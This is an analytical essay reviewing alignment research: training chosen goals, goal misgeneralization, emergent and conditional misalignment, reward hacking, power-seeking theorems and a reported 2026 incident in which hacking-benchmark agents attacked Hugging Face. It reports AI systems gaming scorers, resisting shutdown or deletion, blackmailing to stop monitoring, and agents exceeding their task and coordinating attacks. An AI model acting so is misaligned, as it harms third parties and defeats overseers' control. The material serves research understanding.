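1. The AI works out what everyone would want.
2. It works out what the people who contributed to the project would want, and lets these extrapolated contributors accept or reject the first result.
3. If they reject it, the AI tries again, leaving out the parts of people that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they had unchecked power.
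4. If they reject that too, the AI shuts down.

This could prevent the slavery, but it gives the builders' own values a veto over everybody else's.

Rules for compromise can also go wrong. Bostrom once proposed settling disagreements by letting the parties bargain, with a randomly chosen party becoming dictator if they failed to agree. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that if 1% of people truly wanted to create a hell for everyone else, they could demand the entire future in return for not torturing anyone. Suppose a good future is worth 1 to an ordinary person, hell is worth −100, and nothing at all is worth 0. If bargaining fails, that person can expect 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01, which is worse than nothing, so they would do better to accept the demand. Yudkowsky agrees that this is a decisive objection to the random-dictator rule, and says that anyone who can't reliably notice such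 problems isn't smart enough to implement CEV.

He doesn't recommend CEV for the first superintelligence. Terms such as "know more" and "extrapolate a human" are complicated and depend on value judgements, so designers might first need an AI that reliably understood what they meant. He thinks the first very powerful AI should carry out a limited task that removes the immediate danger, and that people could agree to attempt CEV afterwards.

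## Whether training can instil a chosen purpose

Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody knows how to train an AI to pursue a chosen target, whether diamonds, deference or the good of all sentient beings. Turner's 2022 essay *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* is the fullest attempt to show that training could instil a simple target. It describes how ordinary training methods might produce an AI that cares about diamonds while it is stupid and still cares about them once it is extremely intelligent.

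Turner's exercise is meant only to show whether training can give an AI a chosen goal, so he accepts a result in which the AI kills everyone. The AI has to make a great many diamonds, but it can have other goals too. He isn't trying to build a diamond maximizer, which he considers "anti-natural".

### Turner's plan

Turner pictures a trained agent as a collection of drives, which he calls *shards*. Each drive affects the agent's decisions in certain situations, as when somebody wants pretzels only while walking past a bag of them. The plan is to make the drive for diamonds the strongest:

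1. Train a large network to predict many kinds of data, with extra material about diamonds. Then train it to control a robot by imitating people, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. The network should now have a concept of diamond.
2. Reward the robot for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching other things.
3. Set it harder and harder tasks, with a diamond and a reward at the end of each.
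4. Let it learn how its own training works. If diamonds are what it mainly wants by then, it will protect that drive.
5. Wait for its drives to settle their conflicts. The result should be an agent with stable goals, among which diamonds come first.

In the second step, many different rules would earn the robot its reward. Turner lists objects to put in front of it that would separate them:

| Rule the AI might learn | Object that would expose it |
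|---|---|
| Approach any object | Five chairs |
| Approach small objects | A small object that isn't a diamond |
| Approach shiny white objects | A shiny white object that isn't a diamond |
| Approach gems | A sapphire |
| Approach whatever the camera can't tell from a diamond | None of these |

Turner suggests that researchers could look inside the network and choose training examples that it can tell apart only by using its concept of diamond. He would do this early, before the AI knows that it is being trained. An AI that knew this might avoid shiny objects just to stop its trainers from changing it.

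The trainers also want the AI to prefer more diamonds to fewer. They offer it a choice between two diamonds for certain and a 50% chance of five. The gamble yields 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 diamonds on average, so they reward the AI for taking it and penalise it for choosing the certain two.

The third step is supposed to make the AI intelligent without changing what it wants. If it plays 100 games of chess and solves 100 mazes, training strengthens its chess-playing and maze-solving drives 100 times each, and its diamond drive 200 times. Turner expects the AI's concept of diamond to survive for the same reason. The AI may develop stranger and more efficient concepts, but the old one keeps leading to reward, so training is unlikely to replace it. If he is right, the AI would largely avoid the problem of ontology identification.

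By the fourth step, the AI can predict that some changes to itself would lead to fewer diamonds. It can test each change on an isolated copy, go back to an earlier version of itself, or temporarily stop learning. Turner thinks this would be easier for the AI than alignment is for people, because it can read and edit its own network and its successors would be modified versions of itself. So the instrumental convergence that makes AIs resist correction would here preserve the AI's goal, whether it is the one its makers chose or a wrong one.

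The AI has other drives by now, including ones for power, reward, games and, weakly, human approval. Some of these conflict. In Turner's example, the AI goes to look at some nearby diamonds and so misses its only chance to acquire 100 more somewhere else. If it had collected the 100 first, it could still have looked at the nearby ones later. The second plan satisfies both drives at least as well, so the AI has a reason to rewrite itself to choose such plans consistently. Turner calls this settlement a *values handshake*.

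He made up many of the details and expects some of them to be wrong. He leaves open, for example, what happens to a drive to be "near" diamonds when an AI that thought it was a robot learns it is running on a server farm. He expects human values to be harder to instil than a drive for diamonds, but not fundamentally harder.

### Soares's objections and Turner's replies

Soares doubted that the plan would produce an intelligent AI. He said that training only on diamonds gives you an unintelligent robot that moves towards diamonds, and that adding tasks that require thought also rewards other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Turner replied that his curriculum does require thought, since trainers can take any task that leaves room for great skill and put a diamond at the end. He also thought the AI could surpass the people it imitated, because simple formulas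 often beat experts at combining the features that those experts identified as important. An AI might likewise do better than its teachers by rearranging the skills it had copied from them.

He agreed that such an AI would have drives unrelated to diamonds. This matters less to him than to Soares, who wants a way to make an AI optimize for only one thing.

Soares also expects the AI to learn the wrong drives. It might want glittering things, or stones cut in a certain style, or to be close to diamonds whether or not it makes any. Turner considers this one of the most likely ways his plan could fail, but he thinks fairly simple measures could plausibly prevent it. He also asked why the AI would want these things instead of diamonds, when it could want both.

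They disagree most about reflection. Suppose a man greatly enjoys mocking a rival group but feels slightly uneasy about it. Soares points out that you can't tell from the strength of these feelings which one he will keep after thinking it over. Similarly, an AI's diamond drive could be its strongest throughout training, and the AI could still give it up after reflection.

Turner thinks a drive's strength is at least some evidence that it will last. The pleasure of mockery might lose out because it conflicts directly with other powerful drives, such as kindness. A drive to make diamonds conflicts with a drive to make staples only because both need materials and energy, which can be divided between them. He also argues that an AI choosing new goals mainly by how many diamonds they would produce wouldn't choose goals that produced none.

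That argument is sound if the diamond drive determines the AI's choice, but Soares doubts that it would. Another participant in the discussion suggested that the drives most involved in planning and reflection, such as those for power or science, would have the advantage. An urge to eat ice cream when you see it can affect what you do every day without being something you would build your life around, and the AI might come to see its attraction to diamonds the same way.

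Both sides cite human evolution. One participant noted that people have become far more capable and most still have children. Another replied that richer and better educated people tend to have fewer, and that a birth rate below replacement eventually leaves no descendants. If every couple had 1.5 children, each generation would be about three-quarters the size of the last, and the tenth about 6% of the original size. So even if people still want children after reflection, that drive can be too weak to achieve what it was selected for.

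The plan also relies on the diamond drive forming first and then crowding out its rivals. A commenter on *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* doubts that this would happen in very large networks. Each step of training changes them only slightly, so training may strengthen every rule that fits the rewards, and the drives for diamonds and glitter would then grow together. The commenter adds that large networks are also trained on more data, which might restore the importance of what they learn first. Experiments could test this.

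### The coin at the end of the level

Experiments show that small game-playing agents can learn the wrong goal even when the target is simple and the reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids monsters and obstacles, and collects a coin. The agent was rewarded only for collecting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training.

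When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is *goal misgeneralization*, where an agent's abilities carry over to a new situation but the goal its trainers intended doesn't.

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment and tested its agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. This was only slightly better than a program that only moved and jumped to the right, which got it in 55.50% because the coin is often on the way. In one level, the agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it, with the coin just behind the agent.

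Researchers could easily prevent the wrong goal once they knew about it. Langosco and colleagues found that agents did far better when the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels. In the replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough to make the agent go for coins anywhere. Armstrong and colleagues used a different method, which worked out two goals that fitted the training data and showed a person an example of each. After the person picked the right goal and the agent trained on it, the agent got the coin 71.70% of the time. The result is hard for outsiders to check because the method belongs to the researchers' company.

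A little variety in training isn't always enough to instil the intended goal. In a maze where the reward was cheese in the top right corner, agents learned to go to the corner. They kept using the location as a guide even when the cheese could be anywhere in a moderately large area around it.

Two other experiments by Langosco and colleagues bear on the dispute between Turner and Soares. In one, they rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training showed whether the trainers cared about colour or shape, so its preference for colour came from its own tendencies.

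In the other, an agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. The researchers then provided twice as many keys as chests. The agent often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. It had come to treat a means as an end. Soares fears the same will happen with thinking, and Turner himself expects it to happen with power.

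Training can instil the wrong goal even when the intended target is as simple as a coin. But a simple target makes mistakes easier to notice and correct. Anyone can see whether the agent took the coin, and moving the coin shows which of the two goals it learned. It is harder to tell whether an agent has learned kindness or only behaviour that looks kind.

These agents learned from the pixels of a game and had no concept of a coin beforehand. Turner's plan starts with a network that already has a concept of diamond, so it might need fewer examples. But language models, which start with human concepts, can learn far more from narrow training than their trainers intended.

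### Bad code and bad character

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a small set of 6,000 examples. In each one, a user asked for help with programming and the assistant gave code with security flaws without mentioning them. The resulting model wrote insecure code, but it also sometimes praised Nazis, lied and gave dangerous medical advice when people asked about other things. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

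How often the model gives misaligned answers depends on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the original model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but 6% of the time on a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. Most of the effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for the same insecure code for a security course, so that the assistant was no longer deceiving anyone.

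Many researchers have since reproduced the effect with other data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) used 168 questions about other subjects to test models trained on harmful medical, financial or sports advice. The models gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight models and 13 sets of training data. Models trained on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no effect, so the bad answers caused it. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways.

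The cause is still disputed. Domingues and colleagues distinguish explanations based on a bad "persona" inside the model, on the intentions that the training examples imply, and on the training process itself.

Nadaf tested the first of these on a 14-billion-parameter model. Before fine-tuning it, he had it read the same answers twice, once after a message describing the speaker as reckless and once after a message describing the speaker as careful. The differences in the model's internal activity gave him a small set of directions associated with recklessness, which were similar across four unrelated subjects. When he blocked those directions throughout fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Blocking random directions made no difference. Adding the reckless directions to the original model, with no fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the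 time.

This is good evidence that the persona existed before the bad training and that the training made use of it. However, blocking the persona also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad habit, so Nadaf hadn't found a way to teach the habit without the persona. The comparison with educational code also didn't come out as expected in his model. Training on insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and training on the educational version 4.5% to 8.0%. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) also criticises explanations of this kind for depending on complicated and subjectively defined changes to a model's internal activity.

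Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found further signs that the original model matters. Its internal activity while processing a question before fine-tuning could predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. They also varied the learning schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned in general, and found no strong example.

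Some of the reported effects are fragile. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad again. The model seemed to recover after about 40 good examples and to resist the second round of bad ones. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and most of this rapid recovery disappeared when the researchers made the lengths similar. They still reproduced the original effect, so their result is mainly a reason not to assume that a little good training can undo it.

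Emergent misalignment, in which training on examples of one kind of bad behaviour can make a language model worse in general, suggests that a model's traits are linked. If they are, training wouldn't get each part of a complicated goal right or wrong independently, which could make human values an easier target than their complexity suggests. Good examples may also be able to make a model better in general, though the emergent misalignment experiments mostly show models getting worse.

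Linked traits cause more trouble when the target is simple. Trainers who taught a language model to make diamonds at people's expense might also teach it that it was the sort of character who would do this. It could become deceitful or cruel, and the trainers wouldn't notice if they measured only how many diamonds it made.

### Misbehaviour that waits for a cue

Several methods seem to prevent or reverse emergent misalignment. Developers can mix good examples with the bad ones, train on good examples afterwards, or tell the model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable. The last method, called *inoculation prompting*, is meant to keep the permitted bad behaviour from giving the model a generally bad character.

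In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed that all three can hide the problem instead of removing it. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions, but when they changed one question to mention being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers to that question were misaligned.

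Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations produced a larger effect. The table shows how often GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the same general questions, with and without an instruction to format them as Python code.

| Share of insecure code in training | Ordinary questions | Questions with the formatting instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |

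Training on 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code didn't fully remove the effect. Inoculation prompts could become cues, as could prompts with a similar form but the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller when models trained on answers they had written themselves or on examples that included reasoning.

This fits Turner's view that drives depend on the situation, and it shows why his plan is hard to check. An AI could pursue diamonds in every test and still have another drive that takes over only in circumstances its trainers didn't think of. An AI trained to be kind could have the same fault. A simple target makes each test easier to score, but it doesn't help trainers choose which situations to test.

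### What models learn from rewarded cheating

Few developers would deliberately train a model to give bad advice. They are much more likely to accidentally reward cheating, for instance when a model makes a faulty program pass its tests. Such cheating is called *reward hacking*.

In *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained models on 1,073 examples of harmless cheating, such as a bad poem that scored well on a crude measure of poetry. They had already removed any dishonest or dangerous examples. After this training, GPT-4.1 tried to cheat at chess 94% of the time. It also sometimes wrote that AIs should rule over humans, encouraged a user to poison her husband, or tried to copy itself to avoid deletion. It gave misaligned answers less often than models trained on insecure code.

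Examples of cheating at programming didn't have this effect on their own; the model needed to see many kinds of cheating. However, the model in this study only imitated examples, whereas developers often use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The result is therefore only partly reassuring about programming, where developers use automatic tests most.

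Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to cheat at programming through reinforcement learning went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the general result with a different model, Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so that honest solutions would fail, and told it about ways to cheat. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it eventually did so nearly all the time, and its misalignment rose as cheating became more frequent. The misalignment tests included chances to blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system and to frame a colleague for breaking financial rules.

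Jose and Stastny then tried two ways of preventing this:

| Training | Misalignment after learning to cheat (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Reward for cheating, with no other measure | 0.25 to 0.36 in different runs |
| The same, with a message saying that cheating is acceptable here | About the same as models that never learned to cheat |
| The same, after reading about 56,000 documents that present cheating as compatible with good behaviour | 0.37 to 0.55 in different runs |

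The message worked, although researchers at the UK AI Security Institute measured no benefit from such messages in their own replication. After reading the documents, the model called cheating fine, defended this view in debates and approved of its own cheating, but it still became more misaligned than a model that hadn't read them.

But documents could create a *new* association. Jose and Stastny trained another copy on about 19,000 documents claiming that AIs that cheat tend to judge actions by their consequences. When that copy learned to cheat, it also began to judge actions by their consequences much more often. Learning to cheat didn't have this effect on a model that hadn't been trained on the documents. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents like these can add an association but can't easily override one learned from the original training data. They used one model, one set of problems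 and far less text than a developer could, so more training might override such an association.

If they are right, the associations a model has already learned could help or hinder trainers who want to give it a particular goal. Most text about diamonds doesn't connect them with right or wrong, so it might be easy to train a model to value them. Training it to put diamonds above people's lives would go against much of what it has read, unless it learned to play a villain. Existing associations would probably help trainers who want a kind model, since people write about kindness, honesty and fairness as parts of a good character.

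The trainers couldn't tell from the model's own statements whether they had succeeded. In every test Jose and Stastny gave it, their model seemed to sincerely hold the view they had taught it, yet further training still changed it in the way they had tried to prevent. Further training might likewise change an AI that says it loves diamonds and seems sincere.

Cheating can undermine either kind of target, but it should be easier to prevent when the target is diamonds, because engineers can improve the detector. If fewer cheats succeed in training, the AI should have less cheating to generalize from.

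### Comparing two targets directly

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison so far of different values instilled with the same examples. It used two copies of a small language model. One was trained on documents that attributed certain tastes in cheese to a concern for affordability, and the other on documents that attributed the same tastes to a love of America. Both were then trained on identical conversations in which an assistant expressed those tastes, for instance by preferring cream cheese to Brie.

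The first copy then preferred cheaper things in fields such as art and transport, while the second expressed more pro-American opinions. The examples were consistent with both values, and what each copy had read beforehand determined which one it learned. This suggests that the trainers in Turner's plan could supplement their decoys with an explanation of why the AI should approach diamonds.

In tests where an AI agent learned that it might be replaced and could do harm to prevent this, one model misbehaved 68% of the time. Training it first on documents explaining how it should think about such situations, and then on examples, reduced this to 5%. Training on examples with reasoning, but without the documents, reduced it only to 48%.

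Li and colleagues also compared ways of writing the documents. With a bare list of rules, the same model twisted its safety rules to justify harm in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12%, and explaining the values behind the rules reduced it to 2%. So a target that includes more detail or explanation can be easier to instil than a shorter one, at least in a model that already understands the reasons.

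Such effects may not last. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, the effects of training on documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear after the model was trained on reasoning. On more realistic tests, models trained on documents about aligned AIs differed little from those trained on documents about misaligned AIs.

Affordability and patriotism are both human values, so the cheese experiment doesn't show whether a non-human-centred target would be easier to instil. To find out, researchers could have two identical copies of a model manage a simulated economy. They would train one to choose the plans that produced the most diamond and the other to choose the plans kindest to the inhabitants, using the same method and number of examples. They would then test both on cases where the target and the proxy a model would most easily learn instead favour different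 plans, and repeat the tests after further training on something unrelated.

Diamonds are easier to judge than kindness, so a difference between the copies might be due to better labels rather than the goal's simplicity. The researchers could control for this by giving the diamond copy an unreliable detector in some runs.

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The diamond copy does better even when its labels are no more accurate | Complexity itself makes a target harder to instil, as Harms expects |
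| The diamond copy does better only when its labels are more accurate | The main advantage of a simple target is that people can check it |
| Both copies often follow the proxy | Choosing a simple target helps little, as Soares expects |
| The kindness copy does better | Concepts learned from human text help more than simplicity does |

This wouldn't settle the dispute about reflection, because the copies would have no say in their own development. A further experiment could let each copy choose the training examples for its successor. If 95% of the drive for diamonds survived each generation, about 60% would remain after ten.

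## Whether a narrow purpose keeps an AI's behaviour narrow

If training works, and an AI wants only what its makers chose, that at least ten paperclips exist, it still may not stop after making ten. People who want little usually do little, but that is partly because they also want to rest, stay out of prison and get on with their neighbours, and this AI would have none of those reasons to stop.

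### Ten paperclips

An AI that scores 1 if at least ten paperclips exist and 0 otherwise could buy some wire and bend it, with a 99% chance of success. Or it could first take control of the local factories, power supply and police so that nothing can interfere, which raises the chance to 99.99%. If it maximizes its expected score, it will take control, because that makes success more likely. As with Bostrom's 32 paperclips, capping the number of paperclips in the goal doesn't limit the AI's effort.

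A small goal does make the AI easier to deter. Suppose a takeover attempt has a 2% chance of failing, and if it fails, the AI makes no paperclips. Its expected score from the attempt is 0.98 × 0.9999, or about 0.98, so it would rather bend the wire than try to take over. The same risk wouldn't deter an AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible if taking control let it make a million times as many.

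But the AI can avoid this by making the paperclips first. Once it has ten, a failed takeover won't set back its goal unless somebody destroys them. Any remaining doubt, such as whether someone will melt the paperclips down, gives it a reason to attempt a takeover.

Designers could instead subtract a penalty for side effects:

score = (chance of ten paperclips) − λ × (side effects)

The number λ sets how much side effects matter. Suppose bending wire causes 1 unit of side effects and taking control causes 1,000.

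| λ | Do nothing | Bend wire | Take control | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.9999 | Take control |
| 0.000001 | 0 | 0.989999 | 0.9989 | Take control |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.989 | −0.0001 | Bend wire |
| 2 | 0 | −1.01 | About −1,999 | Do nothing |

The AI chooses bending wire over taking control when λ × 999 exceeds 0.0099, which means λ is above about 0.00001. If λ is above 0.99, the AI does nothing. Designers who chose λ = 0.001 could therefore be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction and still get the plan they wanted.

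The hard part is getting the 1 and the 1,000, because somebody has to define side effects in a way that lets the AI calculate them for any plan. If the measure were the number of atoms a plan moves, digging a large hole would score worse than stealing the codes for a nuclear weapon. Counting every difference the plan makes doesn't work either, because even bending wire changes the weather slightly and, eventually, who is born. As with other bounded tasks, the designers mostly want to count the changes that matter to people.

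Designers who want to limit an AI's side effects also have to decide what to compare the outcome with. If they compare it with a world in which the AI did nothing, an AI that cures a dying patient can reduce its measured side effects by making sure the patient dies of something else.

The most serious problem is that the AI searches for high-scoring plans. If the measure mistakenly gives one way of taking control a side-effect rating of 1, the same as bending wire, that plan scores 0.9999 − λ, while bending wire scores 0.99 − λ. The AI then takes control unless λ is so large that it does nothing.

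### What the theorems prove

The paperclip example shows that one narrow goal can give an AI a reason to seek power, meaning control over what happens. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked how many goals give an AI such a reason. They used *Markov decision processes*, simplified worlds in which an agent's actions move it from one state to another. A *reward function* gives each state a number, its reward, and an *optimal policy* is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible.

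Suppose an agent can go left, which shuts it down permanently, or right, where it can choose one of three other states, A, B and C, and stay there. Its only goal is to maximise its average reward in the long run, so it goes to whichever of the four final states has the highest reward.

There are 24 ways to distribute the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 among these states. The agent goes left in the six where shutdown gets the 4, and right in the other 18. With 999 alternatives to shutdown instead of three, it would go left in one case in 1,000.

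Turner and colleagues use the same kind of reshuffling in their proof for more complicated worlds. If the right-hand side contains a copy of everything on the left, then any reward function that favours the left can be turned into one that favours the right by swapping the rewards of matching states. So at least as many of the reshuffled reward functions favour the right as the left, and usually more do.

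This covers very narrow goals, such as caring about just one of the four final states and being indifferent to the rest. Of the four possible goals of this kind, three give the agent a reason to avoid shutdown, the same proportion as for broader goals.

Turner and colleagues found that in the video game Pac-Man, where ghosts chase the player, most reward functions make it best to avoid dying immediately, even though most of them don't resemble the game's own score. This is because a living player can reach thousands of states, instead of the single state left after death.

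*Power* here means how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible goals. If each final state has a random reward between 0 and 1, the best of *k* states has an average reward of k/(k + 1). An agent that has shut down can reach only one final state, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can still choose between two final states has a power of 2/3, and one that can choose among three has 3/4.

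The results depend on several assumptions:

- The agent acts optimally, which trained systems rarely do in complicated environments.
- The world has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in.
- The world has the right symmetries. Irregular random events can break them.
- For the result about shutdown, the agent cares about its average reward over unlimited time.
- "Most" treats every reshuffling of the rewards as equally important, although designers don't choose goals by shuffling.

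Turner and colleagues acknowledge these limits but expect the main conclusions to also apply to trained systems. They also say they don't yet formally understand when an agent that seeks power will take it from others.

Turner proves in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that the option that gives an agent more power is not always the better one. A simple example produces the same numbers as his proof. Suppose an agent wants to reach its favourite of three places as soon as possible. The road north leads to all three, but the road north-east is a quicker way to two of them. Going north gives the agent more power (3/4 against 2/3), but it is the better choice for only one of the three possible favourites, the place that the north-east road doesn't reach.

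### What the critics dispute

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, distinguishes between what would be useful for an AI to have and what it would be rational for it to pursue. For example, being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take too much time and might not work. Thorstad draws the same distinction in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. He also challenges the argument that, because of instrumental convergence, it is hard to find useful goals for which power has no value.

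Gallow's example of such a goal is delivering a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to acquire resources would only delay the delivery. This is a good counterexample to the claim that every goal leads to a takeover, but it depends on the AI being in a hurry. If the AI wanted to be as *certain* as possible of delivering the milk, it would have the same reason to acquire resources as the AI with the paperclips. Even the AI in a hurry would have no reason to stop at red lights unless stopping got the milk there sooner.

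Gallow then asks what a superintelligent AI would do if its desires were random. Every complete way the world could turn out gets its own random score. Given any two options, this AI is equally likely to prefer either. With more options or a series of choices, he finds three biases:

- **Certainty.** The AI is somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance.
- **Keeping its desires.** Suppose that if the AI keeps its desires it can later choose between *a* and *b*, but if it changes them it will end up with *a*. The better of two random scores beats a third random score two-thirds of the time, so the AI usually keeps its desires.
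- **More choices later.** Suppose the AI sees a new prize on each of ten days and can take only one. Nine of its ten possible plans begin with waiting, so it will probably wait.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or better technology. An option that leaves more choices open can also be the more dangerous one. If refusing to play Russian roulette ends the game, but playing and surviving leads to another choice, the AI will tend to play the first round. Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis is mostly false, and that the true parts give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would probably cause a catastrophe.

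Gallow's AI differs from one with a narrow purpose because it has preferences about every detail, including *how* it gets what it wants, so it may simply dislike taking over factories. Gallow thinks this is realistic, since an AI that most wants to calculate digits of pi might not want to interrupt its work to attack humanity. But an AI that wants only ten paperclips gives the same score to every world that contains them, so it has no dislike of taking over that could outweigh even a tiny gain in certainty that the paperclips exist. Gallow's results are therefore more reassuring about an AI with many random desires than about one with a single simple desire.

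The theorems have the opposite weakness, because they are about how many possible goals would lead to a behaviour, while a designer gives the AI a particular goal. If she chooses being shut down as the goal, it doesn't matter that most other goals would make the AI avoid shutdown. If she chooses making paperclips, she has to work out what an AI with that goal would do in its actual situation.

*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* objects that such arguments need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and examines whether existing accounts can support the conclusions about danger. The paperclip example avoids this dispute by assuming that the AI always chooses the action most likely to succeed. Anyone who applies the example to a real AI has to show that the AI chooses in roughly that way.

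*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* rejects the bias towards keeping desires that Gallow accepts, arguing that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue a goal it has. That may be right about rationality, but as Häggström argued, an AI that judges a new goal by its present one will usually reject the new one.

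Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider the possibility that AIs will want some power, but not so much that they would destroy humanity to get it. They point out that a state can seek power without destroying rival states, perhaps because it cares at least a little about the people who live in them. This is a reason to hope that an AI with several concerns would stop short of destroying humanity, but an AI that cares only about paperclips would have no concern for people to restrain it.

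### Designs that aim for enough

If the trouble comes from always choosing the highest-scoring plan, designers could try to build a *satisficer*, an AI that accepts any plan that is good enough, such as one with at least a 95% chance of producing ten paperclips. Bending wire passes this test, but so does taking control. If 900 of 1,000 acceptable plans involve taking control and the AI picks one at random, it has a 90% chance of taking control.

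*Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* goes further by exploring designs with no utility function, out of doubt that any objective function could adequately make a very capable AI behave morally. Such a design would avoid the endless pursuit of certainty, but an AI can come into conflict with people without maximizing anything. If people plan to switch it off before it has made its ten paperclips, it has to stop them or fail, so something besides a modest goal has to prevent it from stopping them.

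A *quantilizer* copies people to some extent. Jessica Taylor, whose doubts about orthogonality came up earlier, proposed the idea in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced. Her example of the danger is a maximizer that trades on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer would work like this:

1. Start with a source of fairly safe plans, such as records of what human traders do.
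2. Rank the plans by expected profit.
3. Pick one at random from the top 10%, say, instead of always taking the best.

No plan can then be more than ten times as likely to be chosen as it was in the source. If one human plan in a million would crash the market, the quantilizer has at most a one in 100,000 chance of choosing such a plan in each decision.

This guarantee gets weaker as the AI becomes more useful. To do much better than people, the AI might have to choose from the top 0.001% of plans, and the guarantee would then allow a crash once in ten decisions. Even the original risk of one in 100,000 gives a nearly 10% chance of at least one crash over 10,000 decisions. Forethought also considers it an open problem how to train a quantilizer.

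Forethought proposes making AIs averse to risk, so that each extra unit of resources is worth less to them than the last. Suppose an AI values resources by the base-10 logarithm of their amount, so that 1 unit is worth 0, 10 units are worth 1 and a million are worth 6. It can have 10 units for certain, or gamble on a takeover with a 10% chance of a million units and a 90% chance of 1. The gamble is worth 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, so the AI takes the 10 units, whereas an AI that valued resources by amount would gamble. Risk aversion doesn't help in the ten-paperclips example, because taking control is the less risky option there.

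Designers could also set a time limit. For example, the AI could score 1 if ten paperclips exist at noon on Friday, with nothing afterwards affecting its score. It would then have no reason to spend ten years building an industrial empire. Work by Turner and colleagues gives this some support. It shows that if rewards are random, an agent that cares only about the next one is as likely to choose a path with few later options as one with many.

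However, a deadline makes the AI indifferent to the later effects of its actions. If the deadline is Friday, the AI could poison a river on Thursday because nobody would fall ill until Saturday. The deadline also wouldn't deter an AI capable of taking control by Friday.

Yudkowsky's task-directed AI is supposed to limit its effort as well as its task. But effort is hard to measure for the same reason that side effects are. An AI might spend five minutes writing a program that then works on the problem for years, or persuade a company to do the work. The limit would have to cover all the work that results from the AI's actions, not just its own use of computing power. Otherwise, the makers still have to rely on the AI accepting correction.

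### What OpenAI's agents wanted from Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents hacking exercises from a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to retrieve a piece of data from a target program by exploiting one specified weakness. This task was very narrow, yet about 700 agents went on to take part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They judged that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the exercise's automatic scorer worked, not stealing answers. Many of the exercises were impossible to solve in the specified way. The agents soon found how to work out the correct flags without solving the exercises, but believed the scorer would check how they had got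 them. They hoped to find clues about the scorer at Hugging Face.

They were mistaken, because OpenAI hadn't included any such check. The agents could have got perfect scores just by handing in the flags.

The table shows the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Reason | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
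| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

AI agents sorted these reasons, and Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the results carefully. The analysis found that about 60% of the agents studied were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30% were mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' attempts.

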